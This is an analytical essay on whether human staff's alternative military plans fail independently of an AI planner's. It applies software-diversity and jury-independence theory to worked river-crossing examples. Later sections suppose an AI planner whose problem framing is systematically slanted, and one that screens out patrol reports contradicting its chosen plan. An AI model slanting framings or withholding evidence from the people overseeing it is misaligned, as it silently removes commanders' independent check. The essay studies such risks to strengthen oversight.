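# Whether human-generated rival options stay independent of an AI planner's framing

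## What a rival option is and what it shares with the machine's plan

In military planning, a commander and staff turn an order from above into a plan that their units can carry out. People did all of this work until recently, but armed forces now give parts of it to AI planners, software systems that draft problem descriptions, plans or options for a commander. These systems are usually built on a language model, a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. A rival option is a plan for the same mission that human staff write as an alternative to the AI planner's. It is meant to protect the commander against a mistake in the machine's work, and it can only do that if the staff does not make the same mistake. The staff could easily repeat the mistake, because they and the software often draw on the same sensor data and manuals, and both may start from the same description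 of the problem.

### From order to decision

Richards and Arrington explain in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data on the enemy, the terrain, supplies and friendly forces that a decision needs. Armies therefore divide the data among sections, and each section follows its own part and passes judgements up.

A fixed sequence of steps brings the slices together. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's current planning manual, the sequence starts with initiation, when the headquarters receives its directive and first tries to frame the problem. During mission analysis, the next step, the staff works out its tasks, the facts it can rely on, the assumptions it must make where it has no facts, and the limits on what it may do. The staff uses this work to produce the problem statement, a short text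 stating what the plan has to solve. The chosen problem, facts, assumptions and measures of success make up the framing, and the staff looks for options within it.

The staff develops courses of action (COAs) only after that, each a complete way of carrying out the mission. It analyses each COA, often with a wargame in which officers play out the option move by move while colleagues play the enemy. The staff then compares the options that still look workable, the commander picks one, and the staff develops it into a full operation plan.

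The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects field experience for the US Army, warns in a planning handbook that when a staff does not know the planning steps well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. A false fact that enters during mission analysis will trouble a practised staff too, because the staff will assume it is true in every option it develops afterwards.

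### Five tests, and what they leave out

An option must meet two sets of criteria before a US Marine Corps commander adopts it. The commander chooses one set, and *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University teaching module, gives speed, risk and a limit on casualties as examples. The other set is standard, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines its five criteria. A feasible option can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available. An acceptable option is worth what the force gives up to carry it out. A suitable option achieves the task and its purpose, a distinguishable one differs from the other options, and a complete one covers all the tasks.

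Distinguishability seems like the test that should keep a rival option independent. Teaching notes from the 1990s by the US Army Intelligence Center and School list the ways options can differ, including how they use reserves, how they group units under commanders, and their scheme of maneuver, meaning how the force moves. Two plans can differ in all of these features of content and still make the same assumption about the enemy.

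In an invented example, a division (ten thousand soldiers or more) must cross a river that runs from north to south. The enemy holds the far bank. Software combines drone video, radar and radio intercepts into a single map, called a fused sensor feed, which shows the southern stretch of that bank lightly defended. The map is wrong, because the enemy has hidden a strong force there. The AI planner proposes crossing at a southern ford at dawn, with tanks in front. The staff writes its own option, which is to cross a few kilometres away, also in the south, at night, with infantry in boats and the tanks in reserve.

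Both options pass the tests. They are feasible because the map shows few defenders, and acceptable because the staff estimates casualties from those same few defenders. Both accomplish the task of getting the division across the river, and both cover the supporting jobs of bridging, air defence and supply. They are also plainly distinguishable from each other. Yet both fail, whether at night or in the morning, because both rely on the map's count of defenders.

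A wargame might catch the error. The Sri Lanka Navy's planning doctrine ranks wargaming as the most reliable way, short of fighting, to understand and improve an option. But officers who play the enemy will normally start from the positions on the map. Someone could ask what happens if the southern bank holds five times as many troops as the feed shows, but that person would already have to distrust the feed, and none of the five tests requires including someone who does.

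### What headquarters are using in 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision) for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds, while commanders still make every decision. The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs it, also includes campaign planning in its scope. Oversight may be thin, since an intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One, for *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within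 seconds’* (2026), that tracking how every agent across the department performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

Planners now have general-purpose chatbots as well. On August 31, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's internal AI platform (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The department describes its version, ChatGPT Mil, as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, for more than three million personnel. The restriction to unclassified work keeps it out of most live operation plans, but the officers who write those plans can still use it for the studies and drafts in which they form their habits.

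NATO instead uses one platform for its whole command structure. In April 2025, its operational headquarters chose the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for military planning, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's security board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Maven mainly connects command systems and their data, but AI models from several makers, including Mistral and Meta, can run on it.

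COA-GPT, which is still experimental, is the closest system to an AI planner in the full sense. It generates courses of action and compares them, and the US Army tried it out in a large exercise in California in July 2026. Its aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

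### Three things "independent" can mean

Suppose a headquarters with an AI planner requires its staff to propose at least one option of their own before the commander decides. The rule keeps officers in practice, and a second plan may expose a blunder in the machine's plan. People who favour the rule will probably describe the staff's option as independent, a word that covers three different conditions. A headquarters can meet the two that are easy to check without meeting the third, which is the one that protects it.

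One condition is that a separate team, not the AI planner, wrote the rival option. A list of names would normally prove this, but authorship has become less clear. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil, he told the whole department in a letter that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (quoted by the Air Force Personnel Center in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). An officer who follows that instruction may ask a chatbot to sketch three river crossings and then polish the best one. The result has a human name on it, but if the AI planner runs on a related model, it is hard to say in what sense a separate team wrote it.

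Another condition is that neither plan influenced the other. Blind drafting is meant to ensure this by having the staff write its own problem statement and options before it sees the machine's. Sealed drafts and time stamps can show that nobody saw the other draft too soon, but they cannot rule out earlier influence, for example through a machine-written summary that the commander read before giving the staff its guidance.

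Protection depends on statistical independence, which means that one planner's failure makes the other's neither more nor less likely. This is a property of a long run of missions, so nobody can establish it from a single pair of plans, a signature or a time stamp.

In the river example, staff who work in a sealed tent, with no chatbot and no sight of the machine's plan, are a separate team free of its influence. Both plans still cross in the south because both started from the same map, and that common cause links their failures. Influence can also help. An officer might read the machine's plan, notice how much depends on the southern bank, and look for a crossing that would work if that bank turned out to be strong. Her northern option exists because she read the machine's plan, and it is worth more to the commander than the one from the tent. The absence of influence is therefore not sufficient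 for protection, or even strictly necessary. The commander needs an option that is likely to survive in the very situations where the machine's plan fails.

When two teams tend to fail together, their agreement can also mislead a commander. A commander who sees both choose the south may conclude that the south must be sound. But if both chose it because of the same map, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the map, and the commander has become more confident without better reason.

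### Four inputs that can carry one error into both plans

NATO's manual includes a shared, comprehensive understanding of the environment among its planning principles, which is sensible for a force that has to act together. The AI planner and the headquarters staff therefore share inputs by design. The most important are data feeds, doctrine, training and the problem statement.

In the river story, the error spreads through data feeds. If the agents that write the machine's options read the same intelligence systems as the staff, a false entry reaches both. Changing the model does not help, because if NATO replaced one company's language model on Maven with another's, the new one would receive the same false map. A second headquarters might not avoid the error either, since a NATO admiral told Janes in March 2026 that the alliance was rolling Maven out across all its operational headquarters.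 Proposed staff cuts could make this worse. Richards and Arrington want AI to reduce the part of a headquarters that produces information, including the synthesis of intelligence, while keeping most of the part that coordinates and answers for the result. They acknowledge that a thinner staff may cope badly with the shocks of combat. The cuts would also weaken the rival option, because the officers who piece intelligence together by hand are the ones most likely to know, from a prisoner or a patrol, that the southern bank is full of troops.

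Doctrine, the official body of principles and procedures, influences both plans more slowly. US Army planners have a dedicated manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), and COA-GPT combines generative AI with military expertise and doctrine, according to its programme manager at the Army Research Laboratory. An out-of-date rule can therefore enter both plans at once. If the manuals give a bridge-building time that predates cheap attack drones, the machine and the staff will both leave the engineers exposed for too long. Doctrine can also magnify an error that came from somewhere else. Under the manoeuvrist approach, a tenet in NATO's manual, planners should set strength against vulnerability. If a map wrongly shows a weak southern bank, two planners who follow that advice will both go south.

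Army doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth have begun using generative AI to publish faster, as Stenson reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026). Task & Purpose describes the same tools reaching authors at the Army's specialist centres. Richard Creed, who directs the doctrine office, calls doctrine a "foundational language" for the force. If models come to supply some of doctrine's substance as well as its wording, staff who follow it when they plan will partly be relying on the models' ideas. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

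Engineers train a model by fitting it to data, mostly text, while armies train officers with courses, case histories and exercises. The two kinds of training can still overlap, since a model may have learned from the same published campaigns that officers study at staff college. Exercises could add to the overlap. At Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a NATO exercise, the Joint Warfare Centre tested Maven features that automated the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing force. *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes*, the centre's own account, reports that staff from all of the headquarters under NATO's operational command took part. If the simulated enemy never hides troops behind a quiet stretch of river, officers who practise against it might stop looking for hidden troops. They may then share a blind spot with the software even when they plan without it.

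The problem statement is the shortest of the four inputs and perhaps the most influential, because it determines what counts as an answer. Suppose higher command wants to stop the enemy from leaving a town on the far side of a river, but the staff's problem statement is "How can the division cross the river by dawn?" Artillery on the near bank might close the roads out of the town without a crossing, but nobody will propose it, because it does not answer the question. The tests will not correct this, because an option is suitable if it achieves the task and its purpose, and the staff now takes both from the flawed statement. A person or program has to prepare the problem before an AI planner can work on it, and in doing so makes part of the plan. A vendor did this preparation before a 2025 Air Force trial that Richards and Arrington describe.

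### Mistakes without a direction, and framings with one

The machine's errors so far have leaned in no particular direction. The feed was wrong about the south, and next month it may be wrong about the north or about fuel. A different danger is an AI planner whose framing consistently favours some outcome. Its problem statements might lead to early attack more often than the orders from above warrant, or to plans that suit a particular weapon. This bias could arise unintentionally from a measure of success that rewards speed, unbalanced training examples or a vendor's default settings. It could also come from deliberate tampering.

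Blind drafting does little against a false entry in a shared feed, because the isolated staff still reads that feed. The staff needs information of its own. Blind drafting could help a good deal against a slanted framing. Officers who go back to the original order and write their own problem statement may see that the task was to close the roads, and that a river crossing is only one way to do it. If they begin from the machine's statement instead, they will write a second crossing, perhaps a better one, and the commander will be free to choose only between plans that solve the problem as the AI planner defined it.

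A slanted framing is also harder to detect than a false map, which the staff discover when the first boats draw fire. The slant may never show in any single operation, since each problem statement can be reasonable on its own and the resulting crossing may even succeed. It would show only over many operations, and only if someone had kept the staff's blind problem statements to compare with the machine's.

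## How separately made plans can fail together

Statistical independence is a property of a long run of missions, so a theory of it has to describe the whole run. Software engineers built such a theory in the 1980s for a similar problem, how to protect aircraft and reactors from programming mistakes. One proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately and run all the versions side by side. A mistake in one version would do no harm as long as the others handled the same input correctly. The proposal therefore depends on separate teams making their mistakes on different inputs.

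### Situations that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs usually don't fail independently. For every input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty of x. If two versions are picked at random from teams that never met, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Over a long run of inputs, the chance of a double failure is the average of θ(x)². This is never smaller than the square of the average of θ(x), which would be the chance if failures were independent. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to the next.

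Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work by different methods and so find different inputs hard. Each team then has a difficulty function of its own, and the covariance of the two functions, their tendency to rise and fall together, takes the place of the variance:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance of the two difficulties

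The formula applies to planning if x is a military situation and "fail" means that the plan would not accomplish the mission. The situation's difficulty for the AI planner is then the share of the planner's runs that would produce a failing plan. Its difficulty for the staff is the share that would produce a failing plan among all the staffs who might have been on duty.

For the river crossing, suppose that 90% of missions are ordinary, and that in these the AI planner and the staff each write a failing plan 5% of the time. In the other 10%, the enemy has deceived the sensors, as with the hidden force on the southern bank, and each planner fails 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each planner fails in 10.5% of missions (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 1.1% of missions (10.5% × 10.5%). Squaring the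 failure rates separately for ordinary and deceived missions gives 3.8% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60²). In a thousand missions, the commander would have no workable plan in 38, compared with the 11 she would expect from multiplying the two overall failure rates. The sensors would have been deceived in 36 of those 38 missions.

The two planners in this example have no contact, but their failures are linked because both plans face the same situation. Before anyone knows how a mission went, the chance that the sensors were deceived is 10%. Once the machine's plan has failed, that chance is 57%, because deception accounts for most of the machine's failures. The chance that the staff's plan fails too then rises from 10.5% to 36%.

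Dividing 3.8 by 1.1 gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 3.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses this ratio for AI systems that write code and other systems that check it. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, a higher ratio means that they fail together more often than they would by chance, and a lower ratio means that they do so less often. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) described the same quantity as a dependency factor for pairs of faults in reactor protection programs. Ghanem points out that the ratio describes a particular pair. A staff can be independent of one AI planner and strongly correlated with another, and if an officer reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, the pair has changed and its ratio may change too.

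Eckhardt and Lee prove that in their model, failures are independent only if the covariance is zero, which requires difficulty to be the same for practically every input. Planners' problems are unlikely to meet that condition. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of varying difficulty with two coins thrown together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Each comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails in 26% of throws, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

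It also follows that reliable planners do not necessarily fail independently. Suppose the headquarters in the example trains its staff and tunes its software on ordinary missions until each fails in only 1% of them. Each one's overall failure rate falls from 10.5% to 6.9%, which helps anyone who relies on one plan. But the two still fail together in 3.6% of missions, hardly fewer than before, and the ratio of this rate to the one expected under independence more than doubles, to 7.6. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a more extreme example, in which every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and all failures occur in the remaining 1%. One version fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so the ratio is about 110.

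### Moving the hard cases apart

The river figures assume that the same 10% of missions are hard for both planners. Suppose instead that the staff stops using the drone feed and relies on its own patrols. The enemy's camouflage no longer misleads it, but fog and flooding keep patrols from reporting, so the staff now fails 60% of the time in a different 10% of missions and 5% of the time in the rest. Its overall failure rate is still 10.5%. In the 80% of missions that are easy for both planners, both fail 0.25% of the time. In the 20% that are hard for one of them, both fail 3% of the time (60% of 5%). Both therefore fail in 0.8% of all missions, which is 0.73 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

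Littlewood and Miller's main result is that forced diversity, or deliberately giving teams different information, methods or people, can in principle make joint failure rarer than it would be by chance. Most real cases presumably fall somewhere between full overlap and none.

| Share of the staff's hard missions that are also hard for the machine | Both plans fail | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|
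| All | 3.8% | 3.5 |
| Half | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| None | 0.8% | 0.73 |

The third row represents independence because one mission in ten is hard for the machine overall, so the staff's hard missions overlap with the machine's as often as they would by chance. Encouragingly, most of the benefit comes well before the overlap reaches zero. A headquarters that moved only half of its staff's hard missions would already avoid 15 of the 38 double failures.

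Littlewood and colleagues think that teams will always differ somewhat in what they find difficult, and that Eckhardt and Lee's version is therefore the pessimistic extreme. They are much more doubtful about ratios below 1, and see no way at present to justify assuming one in a real application. Such ratios do occur, however, and Bishop traced some to pairs of faults in which one program erred only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so they were never both wrong. Roughly the same would be true of a machine that takes every quiet bank to be weak and a staff with standing orders to treat every quiet bank as strongly held. At most one of them could be wrong about a given bank, but the staff would pass up many good crossings.

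A headquarters that aimed only at a low ratio could make its commander less safe, because a separate staff may fail often enough to cancel the benefit of diversity. Suppose the staff has so little information that it fails 40% of the time in every kind of situation. Because its failure rate never varies, its failures are independent of the machine's and the ratio is exactly 1. The machine fails in 10.5% of missions, so both plans fail in 40% of those, or 4.2% of all missions, compared with 3.8% for two planners who share a feed. The staff would have to fail less than about 36% of the time for its independence to reduce joint failures.

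Separation has other drawbacks too. Airbus used forced diversity in the A320's flight control software. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, according to Littlewood and colleagues, because it would have meant restricting the communication between software and system engineers that helped guard against errors in the requirements. A staff that drafts its options without seeing the AI planner's work loses a similar safeguard, such as the chance to ask why the planner's problem statement leaves out a constraint.

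All these percentages count missions in which neither plan would work, so they assume that one workable plan is enough. That is true of the reactor protection systems for which engineers use such models, because either of two monitoring programs can shut down the plant. But a division crosses the river once, with one plan, which the commander has to choose. If she can't tell a good plan from a bad one and tosses a coin, she fails in 10.5% of missions whatever the ratio is. If she picks the workable plan four times out of five when only one works, she fails in 6.5% of missions with a shared feed and in 4.7% when the hard cases don't overlap at all. The theory of coincident failure covers only the staff's independence, but the benefit of a rival option also depends on the commander's judgement.

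### What separation does and does not cut

Philosophers have studied the same problem in juries and crowds. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, draw the causes of people's opinions as networks of arrows and ask which of four kinds of independence each network supports.

Two opinions are unconditionally independent if knowing one gives you no information about the other. Competent people's opinions rarely meet this condition, for the harmless reason that they all respond to the truth. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the next is more likely to think so too. State-conditional independence requires only that the opinions carry no information about each other once the truth, or state, is known. The classical argument for the wisdom of crowds depends on this weaker condition, which fails when the opinions share another cause. In the paper's example, sunny weather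 makes every juror lenient. In the river crossing, the state is the true strength of the southern bank, and the other shared cause is the map. If an analyst learns that the bank is strong and that the machine nevertheless chose the south, she'll infer that the map is wrong and that the staff has probably chosen the south too.

Opinions have common-cause-conditional independence if they are independent once the map and every other shared cause are held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that this holds whenever no opinion causes another. Blind drafting aims to meet that condition by keeping the machine's plan from influencing the staff's, but the map still influences both plans. Eckhardt and Lee similarly assume in their model that teams fail independently on each given input, and they show how much joint failure can remain.

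Their last notion, problem-conditional independence, holds both the common causes and the truth fixed. It usually holds where common-cause-conditional independence does, but it can fail unexpectedly. In their example, two agents each watch one suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. The agents share no evidence. Yet someone who knows that no meeting took place, and hears that the first agent expected one, can work out that the second suspect stayed at home and that the second agent therefore expected no meeting. Separate sources can become informative about each other once the outcome is known, so people reviewing an operation afterwards need some care before they treat a pattern in two staffs' judgements as a sign of contact.

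Adding more staffs who work from the same map would not solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, where each person is more likely right than wrong, and hard ones, where the evidence misleads most people. Under their assumptions, as a group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy rather than certainty. Missions with deceived sensors are hard in this sense, since each planner fails in 60% of them. Suppose a headquarters let several planners vote, and all the misled planners voted the same way. One planner fails in 10.5% of missions, a majority of three in 7.1%, and a majority of five in 6.9%. With more planners, the rate climbs back toward 10%, because the majority of a large group is almost sure to be wrong whenever the sensors are deceived.

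Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding versions first helped and then hurt. Even where adding versions always helped, it helped far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. With one pattern of difficulty that they considered reasonable, it took seventeen versions in their model to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while five would have been enough under independence.

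### How much a second estimate is worth

Plans contain estimates, such as the number of defenders or the hours needed to build a bridge, and for these there is a simpler way to express what sharing costs. Suppose n sources estimate the same number, all equally good, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging the estimates gives an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single source. With truly independent sources the factor would be 1/n. So the n sources are worth as much as

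n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose the staff and the AI planner each estimate the number of defenders on the southern bank, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 200 soldiers. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of 141. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two estimates are equivalent to 1.33 independent sources and the typical error is 173. At a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.11 independent sources and the error is 190, only ten fewer than with a single estimate. Adding more sources with the same correlation (r) can't raise the equivalent number above 1/r. When r is 0.5, five sources are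 equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and ten are equivalent to 1.82, and the limit is 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula, which originated with the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of a hundred human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. At that level of correlation, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The first five alone were worth 1.96. These results cover only correlations between machines on a language task. There is separate evidence on how closely human and machine errors correlate.

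A commander should not apply the formula to whole plans, because she will carry out only one of them. She can average two estimates of a garrison, but a crossing halfway between a northern one and a southern one might be worse than both. Two planners with a low average correlation could still fail together in the situations where she needs the rival plan.

Planners also search for weak spots, which makes a shared failure more likely. A staff that compares twenty crossing sites and picks the one with the fewest defenders on the map will tend to choose a site where the map undercounts them. An AI planner that searches the same map will tend to choose that site too. Even if the two planners' errors are only loosely related across the twenty sites, they can coincide at the one site both choose.

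### Reading too much into agreement

The commander has made no mistakes of her own so far, but when the two plans agree, she may well treat them as separate confirmation even if they rest on the same evidence. This mistake is called correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harm it does.

In the model, a person estimates one unknown number, such as the hours before the enemy's reserve can reach the river. She has a prior expectation, her own evidence and an estimate from an AI system. Each has a precision, which is one divided by its variance, so a higher precision means a smaller typical error. The precisions are τ₀ for the prior, τₕ for the human's evidence and τₐ for the AI's, and T is their sum. The human's evidence and the AI's both consist of many small cues, such as individual reports. The overlap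 λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the AI's estimate draws on a hundred reports and she has read eighty of them, λ is 0.8.

Someone who neglects correlation weights the three by their precisions, as though they were all separate. Her expected squared error, or loss, is then

1/T + 2λτₐ/T²

The first term is the loss she would have if the sources were separate, and the second is the loss added by overlap. If the prior has precision 1 and the human and the AI each have precision 2, then T is 5. The loss is 0.20 with no overlap, 0.28 with half of the cues in common, and 0.36 with full overlap. If she had ignored the AI, her loss would have been 1/3, or about 0.33. At full overlap, she therefore does worse by using the AI's estimate, even though it is as accurate as her own.

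When the overlap is full, the AI repeats the person's own evidence back to her, and the harm comes from counting it twice. She gives that evidence four fifths of the weight when it deserves two thirds, with the rest going to her prior, so any error in it moves her too far. She is also overconfident, since she believes her expected squared error is 0.20 when it is 0.36. If she knew the overlap, she would disregard the repetition and stay at 0.33. At half overlap, she would reach 0.27 by allowing for it, slightly better than the 0.28 of someone who neglects it. In this model, hearing the AI never increases the expected error of a person who allows correctly for overlap.

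Agreement is persuasive because it is strong evidence when the sources are separate. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the probability that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%. Two alarms from separate evidence raise it to 83%, but if both come from the same reading of the same X-ray, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. The doctor sees two alarms either way. Similarly, a commander who sees two plans that both go south can't know which of these probabilities is closer to her situation unless someone has traced where each plan got its defender count. When all nine models in Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been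 right 99.99% of the time.

If the human has fewer than half of the AI's cues, the AI's estimate helps her however imprecise it is. If she has more than half, the estimate helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1), and below that threshold it harms her. With the numbers above and an overlap of 0.75, the threshold is 1.5. But once the AI's precision passes about 2.2, she does worse with its help than the AI does alone, so the pair beats both of its members only in the narrow range between 1.5 and about 2.2. If the overlap rises to 0.83 and the other numbers stay the same, that range disappears.

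Amin and colleagues conclude from this that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually outperform the person it assists. At half overlap and the same human precision of 2, this happens when the AI's precision reaches 3. The conclusion depends on the person failing to allow correctly for the overlap. If she did allow for it correctly, automation would never be the better choice, because her separate cues would always add information. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to notice shared evidence and building AI systems that report what the person does not already know.

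This result is weak support for abolishing rival options. The model covers only the estimation of a single number, scored by squared error. The AI's errors are random noise around the truth, with no systematic bias, and no enemy feeds false cues to the sensors. A real plan is a choice among actions with very unequal consequences, and the staff may contribute an action that nobody else had thought of, which has no counterpart in the model. These objections weaken the forecast about automation more than the account of double counting, since a commander who counts the information from one map twice makes the same mistake whatever she is estimating.

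They also find that if an AI system draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, λ settles at the share of the pool that the human has read, and it stays there even if a stronger model reads more of the pool. Buying a better AI planner would therefore not reduce the overlap, but changing what people read could. An officer lowers λ if she reads patrol reports instead of part of the feed. If she reads them in addition to the feed, λ stays the same, but she has more evidence of her own, which reduces the loss by increasing T.

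### When the planner also chooses what the staff sees

The discussion so far has assumed that neither planner controls the feed, although the enemy may corrupt it. That assumption may not hold for software such as the Pentagon's Agent Network. If the software that writes the options also selects which reports reach the staff, or where the drones look next, its judgement partly determines what the map shows.

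In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, a causal arrow now runs from the machine's opinion to the feed and from there to the staff's opinion. Their guarantee no longer applies, because it requires that no opinion cause another, even indirectly. Blind drafting doesn't restore the guarantee, because the officers in the sealed tent haven't seen the machine's plan but are still reading information the machine selected.

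The effect on joint failure can be large. Suppose that, in the 10% of missions where the sensors are deceived, the machine files any contradictory patrol report as irrelevant whenever it chooses the southern ford. The staff then fails 90% of the time. When the machine isn't deceived, the report reaches the staff, which fails only 15% of the time. Because the machine is deceived in 60% of these missions, the staff's overall failure rate in them is still 60%, and each planner still fails in 10.5% of all missions. But they now fail together in 5.6% of all missions, which raises the ratio of actual joint failures to those expected under independence from 3.5 to 5.1. This change would not show up in the planners' separate records.

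The overlap λ can also mislead here. Suppose the AI has a hundred reports and passes twenty of them to the staff, who have no others. λ is only 0.2, which looks healthy, but the staff knows nothing that the AI doesn't, and a person who combined the two perfectly would do no better than the AI alone. For a rival option, a large share of the staff's evidence must be evidence the AI lacks, whereas λ measures the share of the AI's evidence that the staff also has. The formula also assumes that each side's cues are a fair sample. Reports picked because they fit a plan are slanted, and their average stays wrong however many the staff reads.

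### What only measurement can settle

The theory shows the direction of shared difficulty's effect but not its size. The ratio of 3.5 came from three invented numbers, and other plausible numbers give quite different results. If deception occurs in 2% of missions instead of 10%, the ratio is 2.6. If it still occurs in 10% but raises each planner's failure rate only to 20%, the ratio is 1.5.

Good records of each planner's failures are not enough to determine how often two planners fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies a standard result about overlapping events to pairs of language models, and the result holds for any two planners. The chance that both fail can't exceed the lower of the two failure rates, and it can be as low as zero if the rates add up to less than 100%. Two planners that each fail in 10.5% of missions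 might therefore never fail together, or they might fail on exactly the same missions. The ratio of their joint failure rate to the rate expected if their failures were independent could be anything from 0 to 9.5. Its place in that range depends on the correlation between the failures, and a correlation that looks small can matter a good deal. The 3.8% joint failure rate in the river example corresponds to a correlation of only 0.29.

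Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence "must be measured" rather than assumed. They explain that this is hard because estimating the difficulty of a single input would require running many separately written programs on it. A headquarters would need many staffs to plan the same operation, and then some way of finding out which of their plans would have failed. Experimenters have done the equivalent with programmers, most famously Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program. A headquarters could perhaps approximate it with exercises in which the directors know the enemy's true position.

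Even a good estimate would be an average over planners and situations. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular versions may never fail together, because they fail on different inputs, even if versions in the population they come from fail independently on average. Similarly, two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. A staff with an unusual background might be a far better rival to the machine than the average suggests, and another staff might be far worse. The average would still be useful for deciding how to organise headquarters in general.

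A very cautious commander who has no measurement of how her sources are correlated has little reason to consult a second one. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best result she can guarantee under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states (the bank is weak or strong) and two actions (cross or wait), she can do this by relying on a single source and ignoring the rest. Few commanders are that cautious, and in more complicated decisions the best guarantee can require several sources. The result also concerns evidence about actions already being considered. A staff that proposes a northern crossing adds a new action, which the commander may need even if the staff has no information about the southern bank that the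 machine lacks.

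## Experiments in which separate teams worked from one specification

Joint failure is easier to measure in computer programs than in military plans. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave 27 students the same written specification, which states what a program must do, and counted how often their programs failed on the same input. A specification is roughly equivalent to a headquarters' problem statement. Apart from some common schooling, the students shared only the problem and its wording, since they had no machine-written draft to copy and no faulty sensor feed to mislead them.

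### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

The students wrote the decision software for a simplified anti-missile system. The software takes up to 100 simulated radar echoes, treats them as points on a plane, and checks them against fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier research team had used the same problem and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began.

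Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with each other and could ask questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction.

Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The set was different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The experimenters then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

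Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed on between 2 and 9,656 of the million test cases, so even the worst was right 99% of the time. The average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on a software engineering blog, puts the number expected from independent failures at 127, about a tenth as many. Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations. A gap above 2.33 would have let them reject independence with 99% confidence, and they got 100.51. Three or more programs failed together on 704 of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them.

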